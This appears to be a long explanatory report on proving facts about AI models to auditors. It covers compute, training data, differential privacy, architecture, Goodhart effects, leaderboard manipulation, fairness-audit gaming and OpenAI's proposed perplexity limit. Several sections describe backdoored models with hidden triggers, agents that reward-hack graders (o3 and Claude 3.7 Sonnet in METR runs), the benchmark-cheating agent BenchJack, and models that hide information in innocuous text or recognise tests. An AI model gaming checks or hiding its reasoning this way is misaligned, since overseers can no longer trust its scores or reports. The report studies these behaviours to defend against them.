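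Reinforcement learning and distillation weaken the link between compute and capability to different degrees. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) describes growing evidence that reinforcement learning mostly draws on abilities the pre-trained model already has. If so, pre-training compute remains a reasonable guide to the finished model's abilities. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can give the small model new reasoning abilities with little compute. *Scale or Reason?* (2025), which covers models of up to 14 billion parameters, notes that at this size reinforcement learning usually gives worse results than distillation and takes much more compute. If a model trained with 10²⁶ operations teaches one trained with 10²⁴, a proof that the smaller model's training used 10²⁴ operations is valid but leaves out the computation that produced the abilities.

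Models can also solve harder problems if they generate more text or make more attempts before answering. Ansari found that none of the existing compute rules attaches any duty to this computation at the time of use. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a rough measure that includes it:

a · log(C_training) + b · log(C_use)

The weights a and b set how much each kind of compute counts. A provider could prove the first term once, but the second can change with every request, so the auditor would also need proof of a limit on the computation per request.

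These objections weaken claims of low compute more than claims of high compute. A training run above 10²⁵ operations is a good reason to test a model for dangerous abilities, but a run below that threshold is only weak evidence that such tests are unnecessary. In either case, the amount of compute doesn't show how the model behaves. Ansari notes that even researchers who favour compute thresholds want to combine them with capability tests and monitoring after release.

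### Who chose the training data

A provider can also prove that it followed a particular training procedure. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, do this for XGBoost, a popular method that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. In the notation used so far, their relation is

R_train = { ((c, c_D), (w, D)) : Commit(w) = c, Commit(D) = c_D and w = Train(D) }

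or, in words: the model behind commitment c is what the algorithm Train produces from the dataset behind commitment c_D. The proof does not repeat the training. It takes the finished trees and checks, from the leaves up, that each split was the best one available for the committed data. The trees can be checked in parallel, which saves time. The method needs a fixed-point version of XGBoost, whose accuracy was within 1% of the standard version's.

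This relation rules out skipped training steps, data outside the committed set, and a model that the provider wrote by hand instead of training. But it doesn't restrict D, so the provider can still choose data that teach the model to behave badly, as in Luck and colleagues' experiments with decision trees.

An auditor can also ask that the data meet a condition. Melissaris and colleagues suggest combining the training proof with proofs that the data came from approved sources, such as a census, or that the data exclude certain protected works. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose running a public classifier on random items from the committed dataset to show that only a small share are of a prohibited kind.

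Suppose the dataset has ten billion documents and the classifier flags none of 10,000 random ones as instructions for making weapons. The 95% upper bound on the share it would flag is about 3 in 10,000, which still allows three million such documents. Running the classifier on every document would remove the sampling error, but not the classifier's own mistakes. Even a perfectly filtered dataset would not guarantee a harmless model, because a model may work out dangerous information from harmless sources.

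### Privacy proofs and duplicated records

Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure that does imply something about every output. Training is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set A of possible models,

Pr(Train(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε · Pr(Train(D′) ∈ A) + δ

If ε and δ are small, adding or removing one record hardly changes how likely training is to produce any given model. Any result people later get from the model is then almost equally likely with or without that record, whatever prompts they use.

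The standard way to train a model with differential privacy is to limit how far each record can move the weights at each step (clipping) and then add random noise large enough to mask a single record. Testing the finished model can't replace a proof that the provider trained it this way. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) shows that black-box tests can't verify any differential privacy guarantee. Its counterexample is a training algorithm that produces a model with a hidden trigger, which makes the model output its training data.

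Confidential-DPproof lets a provider prove in zero knowledge that it followed the clipping and noise procedure on committed data. Luck and colleagues point out that the privacy claim fails if some people's records appear more than once. Clipping limits the influence of each copy separately, so ten copies can together move the weights ten times as far as one, but the noise is only enough to mask one. The proof remains valid because the provider has followed the procedure exactly.

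The definition shows how much protection a person can lose. With δ = 0, applying the inequality once for each of k copies gives

Pr(Train(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^(kε) · Pr(Train(D′) ∈ A)

where D′ now lacks all k copies. For ε = 1, the bound is a factor of about 2.7 for one copy and about 22,000 for ten. The actual leak may be much smaller, but the certificate no longer rules out a large one.

Luck and colleagues suggest that each person sign their own record with a separate key. The provider would prove that every training record has a valid signature and that no two records use the same key, so it could not copy records. Luck and colleagues leave an efficient version, and protection against other kinds of forged data, to future work. Someone would also have to make sure that each key belongs to a different real person, since otherwise the provider could invent people and sign for them. The idea suits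 medical or bank records better than text from the web, where one person's address may appear in many documents that other people wrote.

### Proving that a model generalises

The sharpness certificate from the earlier discussion of audit data is meant to prove a claim closer to behaviour, that a model does about as well on new data as on its training data. Nobody can compute this directly, because it depends on unseen data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* therefore uses sharpness as a proxy, meaning how steeply the training loss (a measure of the model's error on its training data) rises when the weights change slightly. Earlier research found that models tend to generalise better when the loss barely rises, or is "flat" around those weights.

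Older measures test the sharpness once, at the final weights. Directional sharpness instead pushes the weights through a short series of small changes, usually five or ten, each based on a few random training examples. At step t it records

s_t = ρ · ‖∇L_t(w_t)‖

where L_t is the loss on those examples, ∇L_t is its gradient (the direction and rate of its steepest increase) and ρ is the size of the push. The final score is the standard deviation of log(s_t² / L_t) over the steps. A low score means that the sharpness stayed steady, which the designers take as a sign of good generalisation. The certificate proves that the score for the committed model and dataset is below a public threshold.

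Across 1,152 image classifiers, the score had a rank correlation of up to 0.90 with the difference between test loss and training loss, compared with 0.64 for the best older measure. The team also compared five pairs of models that looked equally accurate to the auditor, although one model in each pair had a fault, such as training on wrong labels or a hidden trigger. Directional sharpness was 3.5 to 16 times as high for the faulty model, while an older measure was at most 1.8 times as high. For a small image classifier, the team estimates that proving the score would take 89 minutes and proving the whole training run would take more than 13 years.

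These results make the score a promising warning sign, but, as the designers say, the certificate verifies the score and not its link to generalisation. Their theorem, which relies on a simplified version of the model, shows that stable models have bounded sharpness, but not that a low score guarantees good results on new data.

The certificate accounts for a provider that departs from the prescribed training procedure, but it still depends on authenticated data. Without authentication, a provider could look for a dataset that gives its model a low score.

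A model can also generalise well and behave badly. For example, a model that learned from its training data to reject valid insurance claims generalises perfectly if it rejects new valid claims just as reliably.

### Architectural limits that hold for every input

Test scores are averages over a sample, but some facts about a model's architecture limit what it can do on any input, including ones no auditor has thought of. These limits follow from the structure of the computation, so training can't remove them.

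The simplest claim about architecture is the number of parameters. A model with P parameters of b bits each can store at most P · b bits. For a billion 16-bit parameters, that is two gigabytes, so no prompt can make the model output three gigabytes of random data from its training set. The parameter count also limits computation, since a dense model performs roughly 2P operations per token, plus some for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. A billion-parameter model that writes 1,000 tokens therefore performs about 2 × 10¹² operations, so it can't try 10¹⁵ passwords one by one within that reply.

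These limits leave a lot of room for harm. Instructions for making a weapon may take up only a few pages, and a model that can't search through 10¹⁵ passwords itself may be able to write a program that does. For mixture-of-experts models, the statement also has to specify whether it counts all the parameters or only those used for each token. The 400-billion-parameter model that FlashProve handles uses about 17 billion for each token. The total limits what the model can store, and the number used for each token limits how much it computes.

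Context length is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. If the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last L tokens, a trigger phrase further back can't affect them. A limit on context also makes the number of possible inputs finite, but there are still too many to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁰ possible inputs of eight tokens.

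The proof has to state this limit for the whole model. In some models, each layer attends to only the last 4,096 tokens, but every layer extends the range by that much again, so with 32 layers information can come from about 131,000 tokens back. The limit also has to apply to the served model. The specification that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose fixes the sequence length during training, but the provider's serving software might allow longer inputs. A service can also work around a short context by saving notes and adding them to later prompts, so the auditor needs to know about any such memory.

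Another useful constraint is that a model has no hidden state, meaning it carries nothing from one step to the next except text that people can read. The basic claim is that the probabilities for the next token depend only on the weights and the visible text, which rules out a secret memory of earlier conversations. A proof can establish this for a given reply by recomputing it from the visible text and random numbers that the provider didn't choose.

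A stricter form also limits how much a model can compute between written tokens. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, information moves only upwards through the layers. A layer's result can influence higher layers at later tokens, but it can return to the first layer only as a written token. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so any chain of reasoning that needs more than 126 layers in a row has to pass through the text it writes. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits. If the model could instead feed its internal vector of 16,384 16-bit numbers back to the first layer, it could pass on up to 262,144 bits per step without writing anything down.

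An auditor could check this in the training specification. The checking program that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe rejects any operation outside a fixed list, and the list has no operation that feeds a vector from the last layer back to the first. The specification is private, so the provider would have to disclose this part or prove that it meets the condition.

The constraint makes long chains of reasoning pass through the text, but it doesn't make the text honest or easy to understand. A model could use harmless-looking text to carry other information. A model with 126 layers may also be able to recognise a test, or select a harmful answer, before it writes a single token.

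## Why a verified measure gets gamed

A proof stops a provider from inventing a score, but the provider can still aim for a high score instead of safety. Suppose a provider serves the chatbot it committed to, the auditor's prompts resemble real use, and the grader usually recognises an unsafe reply. A score of 98% can still mislead, because the provider may have trained the chatbot to please the grader, or tested twenty versions and published the best result. Once a certificate brings customers or regulatory approval, the provider has a reason to try every method of raising the score, and some are easier than making the model safer.

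The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for. All four can affect a proved score.

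Regressional Goodhart happens because a high score usually reflects some luck as well as quality. Suppose the true pass rates of chatbots on the market average 96%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, and a test of 1,000 prompts adds sampling error of about the same size. A chatbot with a proved score of 98% then has an expected true rate of about 97%. This effect occurs without any cheating and applies to every imperfect measure. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), it seems the easiest form of Goodhart to deal with, because an auditor can correct for it with Bayes' rule, as in this calculation.

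Extremal Goodhart happens when a score reaches a range where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. For example, a judge model may agree with human graders about ordinary replies. If a provider trains its chatbot against that judge for long enough, the chatbot's replies may become unlike any that people used to check the judge. The proof then certifies scores that nobody has reason to trust. *Embedded Agency* notes that this form is hard to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

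In causal Goodhart, someone changes a feature that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. An honest provider might notice that safe replies often contain a warning and train its chatbot to add one to every reply. The judge may then pass more replies, even though their content is no safer.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone with a different goal, such as the insurance company that passes an accuracy audit with a model built to deny new claims. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

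The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad and that its "regressional" category is not what Goodhart's original law was about. The first objection matters for audits because the "adversarial" category includes providers that train on test items, providers that hide their bad results and models that exploit faulty graders, and each of these needs a different remedy.

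The damage also depends on how far the score can diverge from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which raising the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur. The small BART model that got its MMLU score by training on the test had such a discrepancy. Such models may be rare, but someone who picks the highest-scoring model from a long list has a good chance of picking one.

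### Paying for one task among several

Employers face a similar problem when they can measure only part of a job. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss proposals to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing for the basic skills the tests cover. Some may also cheat, like a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her pupils the answers to improve her own rating.

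Holmstrom and Milgrom work out the consequences for a homeowner who hires a contractor. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not how much care the contractor takes. They make three assumptions:

1. Care and punctuality draw on the same limited attention, so the contractor's cost depends only on the total.
2. The job is worth nothing to the owner if the contractor takes no care.
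3. The contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed price and will divide it as the owner asks.

If the owner adds any bonus for punctuality, the contractor earns more by moving all attention to the schedule, so no care goes into the work and the job becomes worthless. The best contract therefore pays a fixed price with no bonus, even if the owner can measure punctuality perfectly.

A proved refusal rate, like a contractor's punctuality, is easy to check. Investigating a model's odd behaviour, or searching for dangers that no benchmark covers, is harder to check, like the contractor's care. If the same staff are responsible for both, rewarding them for the refusal rate can draw them away from the other work.

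Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider remedies other than a fixed price. An employer can restrict the activities that compete for a worker's attention, or give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. Similarly, an AI company could fund open-ended safety research outside the team responsible for its certified scores.

### A simple model of a rewarded score

The following model is only an illustration. Let r be real safety work and g be test-specific work, which raises the score without making the model safer. The score is

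S = a·r + b·g

where a and b are the points that each unit of work adds. The proof rules out lying, so the provider can raise S only through r or g. It earns a reward of k per point and, in the first version, pays separate costs of r²/2 and g²/2. It therefore maximises

k(a·r + b·g) − r²/2 − g²/2

which gives r = ka and g = kb. Both kinds of work rise with the reward. With a = 1, b = 2 and k = 1, the provider does one unit of real work and two of test-specific work, and scores 5. Real work supplies one of the five points, or 20%. Doubling the reward doubles both kinds of work, so the model does become safer, but by much less than the score suggests.

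Comparisons between providers are even less reliable. Suppose a rival has a better method of safety work (a = 2) and no way to game the test (b = 0). It does twice as much real work as the first provider but scores only 4.

Now suppose that both kinds of work need the same staff and computing time, so the cost is (r + g)²/2. An hour costs the same on either kind, so the provider spends every hour on whichever earns more points. If b is greater than a, real work falls to zero and g = kb, which gives a score of 4 with the same numbers. If the provider would have done some safety work without any reward, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, even a tiny reward reduces that work to zero.

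Most cases probably lie between these two. A cost of r²/2 + g²/2 + c·r·g lets the kinds of work compete partly, with c between 0 for separate costs and 1 for a fully shared cost. While real work is above zero, it equals

r = k(a − cb) / (1 − c²)

With a = 1 and b = 2, real work reaches zero at c = 0.5, well before the competition is complete. The model leaves out laws, reputation and a provider's own wish to avoid harm, all of which could keep real work above zero.

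Without a proof, the easiest way to get a high score is to make one up. Customers and regulators who know this have little reason to reward the score, so k stays low and there is little to gain from either real work or gaming. A proof makes the score worth rewarding, which raises k. If costs are separate, the higher k leads to more real work, which is a strong argument for verification. If costs are shared and gaming is easier than real work, the higher k moves resources away from safety.

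Which of these happens depends on a, b and c. A stronger proof system changes none of them, but a better test can. For instance, drawing the test items after the provider commits to its weights lowers b. Once b falls below a, a provider with fully shared costs puts all its effort into real work.

### Proving only the best result

A provider can also raise its published score without improving any model, by choosing which result to prove. Suppose it has twenty variants of a chatbot, each with a true pass rate of 80%, and tests each one on its own random sample of 500 items. The standard error of each score is

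√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

The largest of twenty independent errors is, on average, 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the provider can expect its best variant to score about 83.3%. If a certificate requires 83%, a single variant has about a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the twenty passes is about 65%. The proof of the winning score is valid, but it doesn't show that the provider tested nineteen other variants.

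The table shows the expected best score for different numbers of variants, all with a true rate of 80%.

| Variants tested | 500 items each | 10,000 items each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 82.1% | 80.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 80.7% |
| 100 | 84.5% | 81.0% |

The gain is smaller if all the variants answer the same items, because their errors are then similar. A correlation of 0.75 between the errors would halve the gain. If some variants are better than others, choosing the top scorer also tends to find a better model, so only part of its lead is luck.

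Larger samples reduce this problem but don't stop a provider from choosing a flattering metric. If a model is average overall and its ranks on ten benchmarks are unrelated, its best result will, on average, be at the 91st percentile. Real benchmarks are somewhat related, but safety tests disagree enough that a provider free to choose among them can often find one that makes its model look good.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

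Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, allowed this kind of selection. Its users write a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which model i beats model j with probability

π_i / (π_i + π_j)

where π is a model's estimated strength. The method assumes that the scores are not a hand-picked selection.

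*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million votes and 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site let some providers test several variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the three months the team monitored. The team could not see the private scores, so it can't say how much either company gained.

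They therefore ran their own experiment. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069. The margins of error overlapped, as expected, but four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. These margins also overlapped slightly, so luck may explain part of the difference. In simulations, the best score also rose with the number of variants, but the paper is inconsistent about the size of the gain, giving about 100 points for ten variants in a summary and about 50 points for twenty in the main text.

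Private tests also give providers more of the site's prompts, which they can use for training. To see how much the extra data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of Arena data. They compared the copies with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the same site, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
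|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but accuracy on general knowledge fell slightly. The models may really have become better at what Arena's users ask for, but someone who took the leaderboard as a measure of general ability would have overestimated the improvement.

Several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they used Cohere's models in these experiments. They disclose this and say they began the inquiry when one of Cohere's models seemed to get fewer comparisons than its rivals. A cryptographic proof that the site had counted its votes correctly would not have revealed the private tests.

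### Agents that exploit the grader

In tests of agents, the model may game the score even if its provider is honest. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. According to NIST, the US standards agency, agents are especially likely to find unintended solutions because they can often write and run code or use the internet.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases of models gaming evaluations. The evaluation organisation METR saw OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this in more than 30% of its test runs. Another model, IQuest-Coder-V1, reportedly scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, but got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' histories.

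The team also built BenchJack, an AI agent that looks for ways to cheat on benchmarks. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Typically, the agent could access the answers, it shared a working environment with the grader, or the grader relied on results the agent could alter. These scores show what deliberate cheating could achieve, but they don't measure how often ordinary models cheat.

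According to the conference slides for *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, more than half of the agent benchmarks examined had implementation flaws, and an agent could pass one of them by doing nothing. R&D World reports that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a selected version of SWE-bench, after finding flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited. An agent can also reach a correct result by improper methods. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which agents broke procedural rules in 27% to 78% of reported successes.

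Proofs don't fix any of this, because the relation R includes the grader and its bugs. A provider could validly prove a perfect score for an agent that had solved nothing.

Benchmark designers can remove many of the flaws before anyone relies on the scores. Wang and colleagues had BenchJack attack and repair four benchmarks over several rounds. The share of tasks it could exploit fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. After at most three rounds, it could no longer exploit two of the benchmarks, though a different attacker might. The team excluded benchmarks with fatal design flaws, which such repairs can't fix.

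Evaluators can also read the records of what the agents did. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation searched its own logs and found some agents that had obtained solutions and others that had gamed the grader. It had too many records to read by hand, so it gave AI reviewers a list of known kinds of cheating for each benchmark, with examples and a general category for anything else. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that automatic reviewers are unreliable, which is a reason to have people check what the reviewers flag.

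In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, AI reviewers read every leaderboard run, and people then check each finding against the agent's commands. The reviewers count an attempt to game the benchmark only if the agent acted on it, because models differ greatly in how much of their reasoning they reveal. The designers publish these attempts with the scores.

A zero-knowledge proof that discloses only the final score would hide these records. An auditor who accepts such a proof for an agent should therefore ask to read at least a random sample of the agent's runs.

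### How companies can manipulate fairness audits

Researchers have measured how much a dishonest company can gain in a fairness audit, depending on what the audit lets it control. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro et al., 2025) studies audits in which the company picks the sample. It measures fairness with the disparate impact ratio, which divides the lower of two groups' approval rates by the higher. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and many rules require at least 0.8.

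For seven datasets, the team constructed samples that looked fairer than the full data. It then ran seven statistical tests with access to all the data to see whether a supervisor could tell that a sample was unrepresentative. The table shows the highest ratio among the samples that no test flagged.

| Dataset | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
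| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no increase |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

On three of the seven datasets, the company could reach the legal threshold undetected. The bank data were easy to manipulate because only about 1% of cases had a positive outcome, so a few changes were enough. Lafargue and colleagues recommend larger samples, several different tests and access to the full dataset. They also advise auditors not to let the company choose the sample.

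A company may also change its model after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, assume that the auditor checks B decisions and that the company can later use any model that gives the same answers in those cases. They prove that the difference between the two groups' approval rates can then grow by at least

(N − B) / s_max

where N is the number of decisions that the company could reverse to widen the difference and s_max is the size of the larger group. The formula is exact when the groups are equally large.

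Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the audited model approves half of each. The company could later approve the 500 people it refused in one group and refuse the 500 it approved in the other, so N is 1,000. If the auditor checked 200 decisions, the difference in approval rates can still grow from zero to 80 percentage points, even if the auditor chose the best possible 200. The auditor would have to check all 1,000 to rule out any increase.

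Real models are less flexible than in this worst case, and the manipulation that Verma and colleagues achieved in experiments was well below the theoretical bounds. For a simple model trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, little manipulation was possible once the auditor checked more than about 50 records. The bound also assumes that the auditor sees only the model's answers. Proofs that tie later decisions to the committed weights would prevent the swap.

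Without such proofs, an auditor needs a second source of answers. Companies often answer auditors through a special interface, where a dishonest company could run a fairer model than the one its customers use. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, show that an auditor who relies on this interface alone can't detect the deception. They propose comparing its answers with an independent source, such as what ordinary users see.

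The second source can be imperfect. In their test on census data, the auditor had to guess people's gender from their names and was right 94.2% of the time. With 127 cross-checks in a total of 750 queries, the audit caught manipulation 70% of the time. If a company alters a share γ of the relevant answers and the matching method is right with probability p, the expected share of mismatches is

γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

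With p = 0.942, an honest company would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 checks, and one that altered 10% of the answers would produce about 19. The auditor has to estimate p from data the company does not supply, because otherwise the company could understate p and pass its manipulation off as matching errors.

### Registering every run

The most direct remedy for selective proof is to make the unsuccessful attempts public. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a provider can test at once, for example to three. For proved scores, a registry could work as follows:

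1. The provider enters a commitment to each model in a public log, and names the test, before it sees any items.
2. The auditor draws new items for each entry.
3. The provider proves the score for every entry. If a proof is missing after a deadline, the log shows a failure.

With the log, the auditor in the earlier example knows that 83.3% is the best of twenty results. The auditor can then demand a higher pass mark, or retest the winner on new items, where its expected score is again 80%. Proving all twenty scores on 500 items each would cost about 640 dollars at Sable's price, excluding the grader, so cost is not a serious objection. Providers also have legitimate reasons to test unreleased models without naming them, and a log of commitments allows that.

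A registry records only official attempts, so a provider can still test many variants on its own items. Lucky errors on those items won't carry over to the auditor's new ones, but the provider can learn which style of reply the grader scores highly. It could also spread its official attempts over several subsidiaries, so the registry needs rules about which companies count as one provider.

### Drawing the metric at random

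An auditor can make test-specific work less profitable by choosing the metric only after the provider has committed to its weights. In the illustrative model, suppose there are m suitable metrics and each needs its own test-specific work, with its own cost. The auditor picks one at random. Real work raises the score on all of them, but a unit of test-specific work pays off only if the auditor picks that metric, so its expected value falls from b to b/m. With separate costs, the share of the expected score that comes from real work becomes

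a² / (a² + b²/m)

With a = 1 and b = 2, the share rises from 20% for one known metric to 50% for four possible metrics and 83% for twenty. If costs are fully shared, three metrics are enough to make real work more profitable than gaming, because b/m is then only 0.67. A single fixed metric, such as perplexity, lacks this protection.

The calculation overstates the benefit if one trick works on many metrics. Judge-marked tests tended to rank models similarly in Desai and colleagues' study, so training a chatbot to please judges could raise its score on whichever of these tests the auditor picks. Mixing judge-marked tests with human grading and tests with answer keys would make that harder.

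The metrics also have to be good proxies, since drawing at random from poor ones still gives a poor one. With a single draw, a careful provider may get the one metric on which its model does badly, and drawing several metrics reduces that risk. Neither side should control the draw, which the coin-tossing protocol in AudiFair can ensure. The provider also must not be able to withdraw after an unfavourable result and commit again, which the registry prevents by recording the first attempt. Even then, providers have no incentive to prevent harms that none of the metrics covers.

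### The cost of secret tests

An auditor can also keep the test secret. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. Their auditor uses reference data to estimate how a reasonable model would answer, then compares the company's answers with that estimate. If the company knows what the auditor expects, it can choose answers that are both fair and plausible, and pass regardless of how its real model behaves. Keeping the reference data private makes this much harder.

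A test is hard to keep secret if the provider runs the model. On Chatbot Arena, a developer that connects its model through its own servers receives every prompt users send to the model. A test sent to a provider's ordinary service therefore stops being secret the first time the auditor uses it. Running both the model and the test inside an enclave, as in *Attestable Audits*, prevents this.

The main drawback of keeping a test secret is that the public can't check it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes the risks of relying on evaluators that hide some or all of their testing process, and names Scale AI's privately curated leaderboard as an example. Outsiders can't tell whether the questions are sound, whether the grader works, or whether one provider saw the questions early. An evaluator that also sells data or services to the companies it ranks would have a conflict of interest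 that nobody else could investigate. BenchJack found 219 flaws in benchmarks it could inspect. Keeping those benchmarks secret would have made the flaws harder for cheats to find, but also harder for anyone to repair.

A compromise is to keep a test secret only for a limited time. The evaluator publishes a commitment to the items and the grader's code before the first audit, and releases the items when it retires the test. Anyone can then confirm that every provider took the same test, look for bad questions and rerun the grader on the recorded replies. But the evaluator has to write new items for the next round, and if it retires its tests once a year, people could rely on a faulty score for up to a year before outsiders can find the fault.

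## Perplexity as a proposed limit on AI capability

A limit on how capable models may become would give providers a reason to score badly, whereas a safety certificate gives them a reason to score as well as they can. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed such a limit and suggested basing it on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other measurements. Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own figures and several objections.

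### How to calculate perplexity

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Perplexity depends only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of n tokens x₁, …, xₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average is 1.15. The perplexity is exp(1.15), or about 3.2, so the model did as well as one that chooses evenly among about three tokens at every step. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

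The average itself, 1.15 here, is the log-perplexity, which developers usually call the loss. A lower loss is better, so developers minimise it during pre-training. Both companies report their figures as log-perplexity.

### What OpenAI proposed

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for the measure on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Under his proposal, developers would agree on a first limit and commit not to cross it until people can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

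Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, with limits that could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their reason: even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they call perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ and want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor the models.

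Pachocki set no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone or who would verify it.

### The case for perplexity

Pachocki's main argument is that OpenAI's most surprising advances came with lower loss. The table shows the loss levels he gives and the corresponding perplexities, assuming natural logarithms.

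| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The differences look small, with the typical probability of the correct next token rising only from 37% in the first row to 47% in the third. But the loss can still separate models, while most benchmarks from the days of GPT-3 no longer could by the time of GPT-4. A limit on loss might also hold back abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which a list of dangerous-capability tests can't do.

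The measure also works whether people or AI systems did the research. Pachocki thinks AI could produce many improvements in pre-training as early as 2027, faster than monitoring can keep up. A limit on training compute would miss these improvements, and it may already miss a lot. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

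Perplexity also avoids several weaknesses of a proved safety score, because it can be measured without a judge model, an invented scenario or an agreed definition of "safe".

No one knows what danger corresponds to a given loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki agrees that this was not clear in advance. Setting the first limit at 0.70 rather than 0.72 will therefore be a guess.

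### Anthropic's figures and objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in return and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

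First, loss does not account for reinforcement learning. The table below gives figures from *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*).

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
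| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

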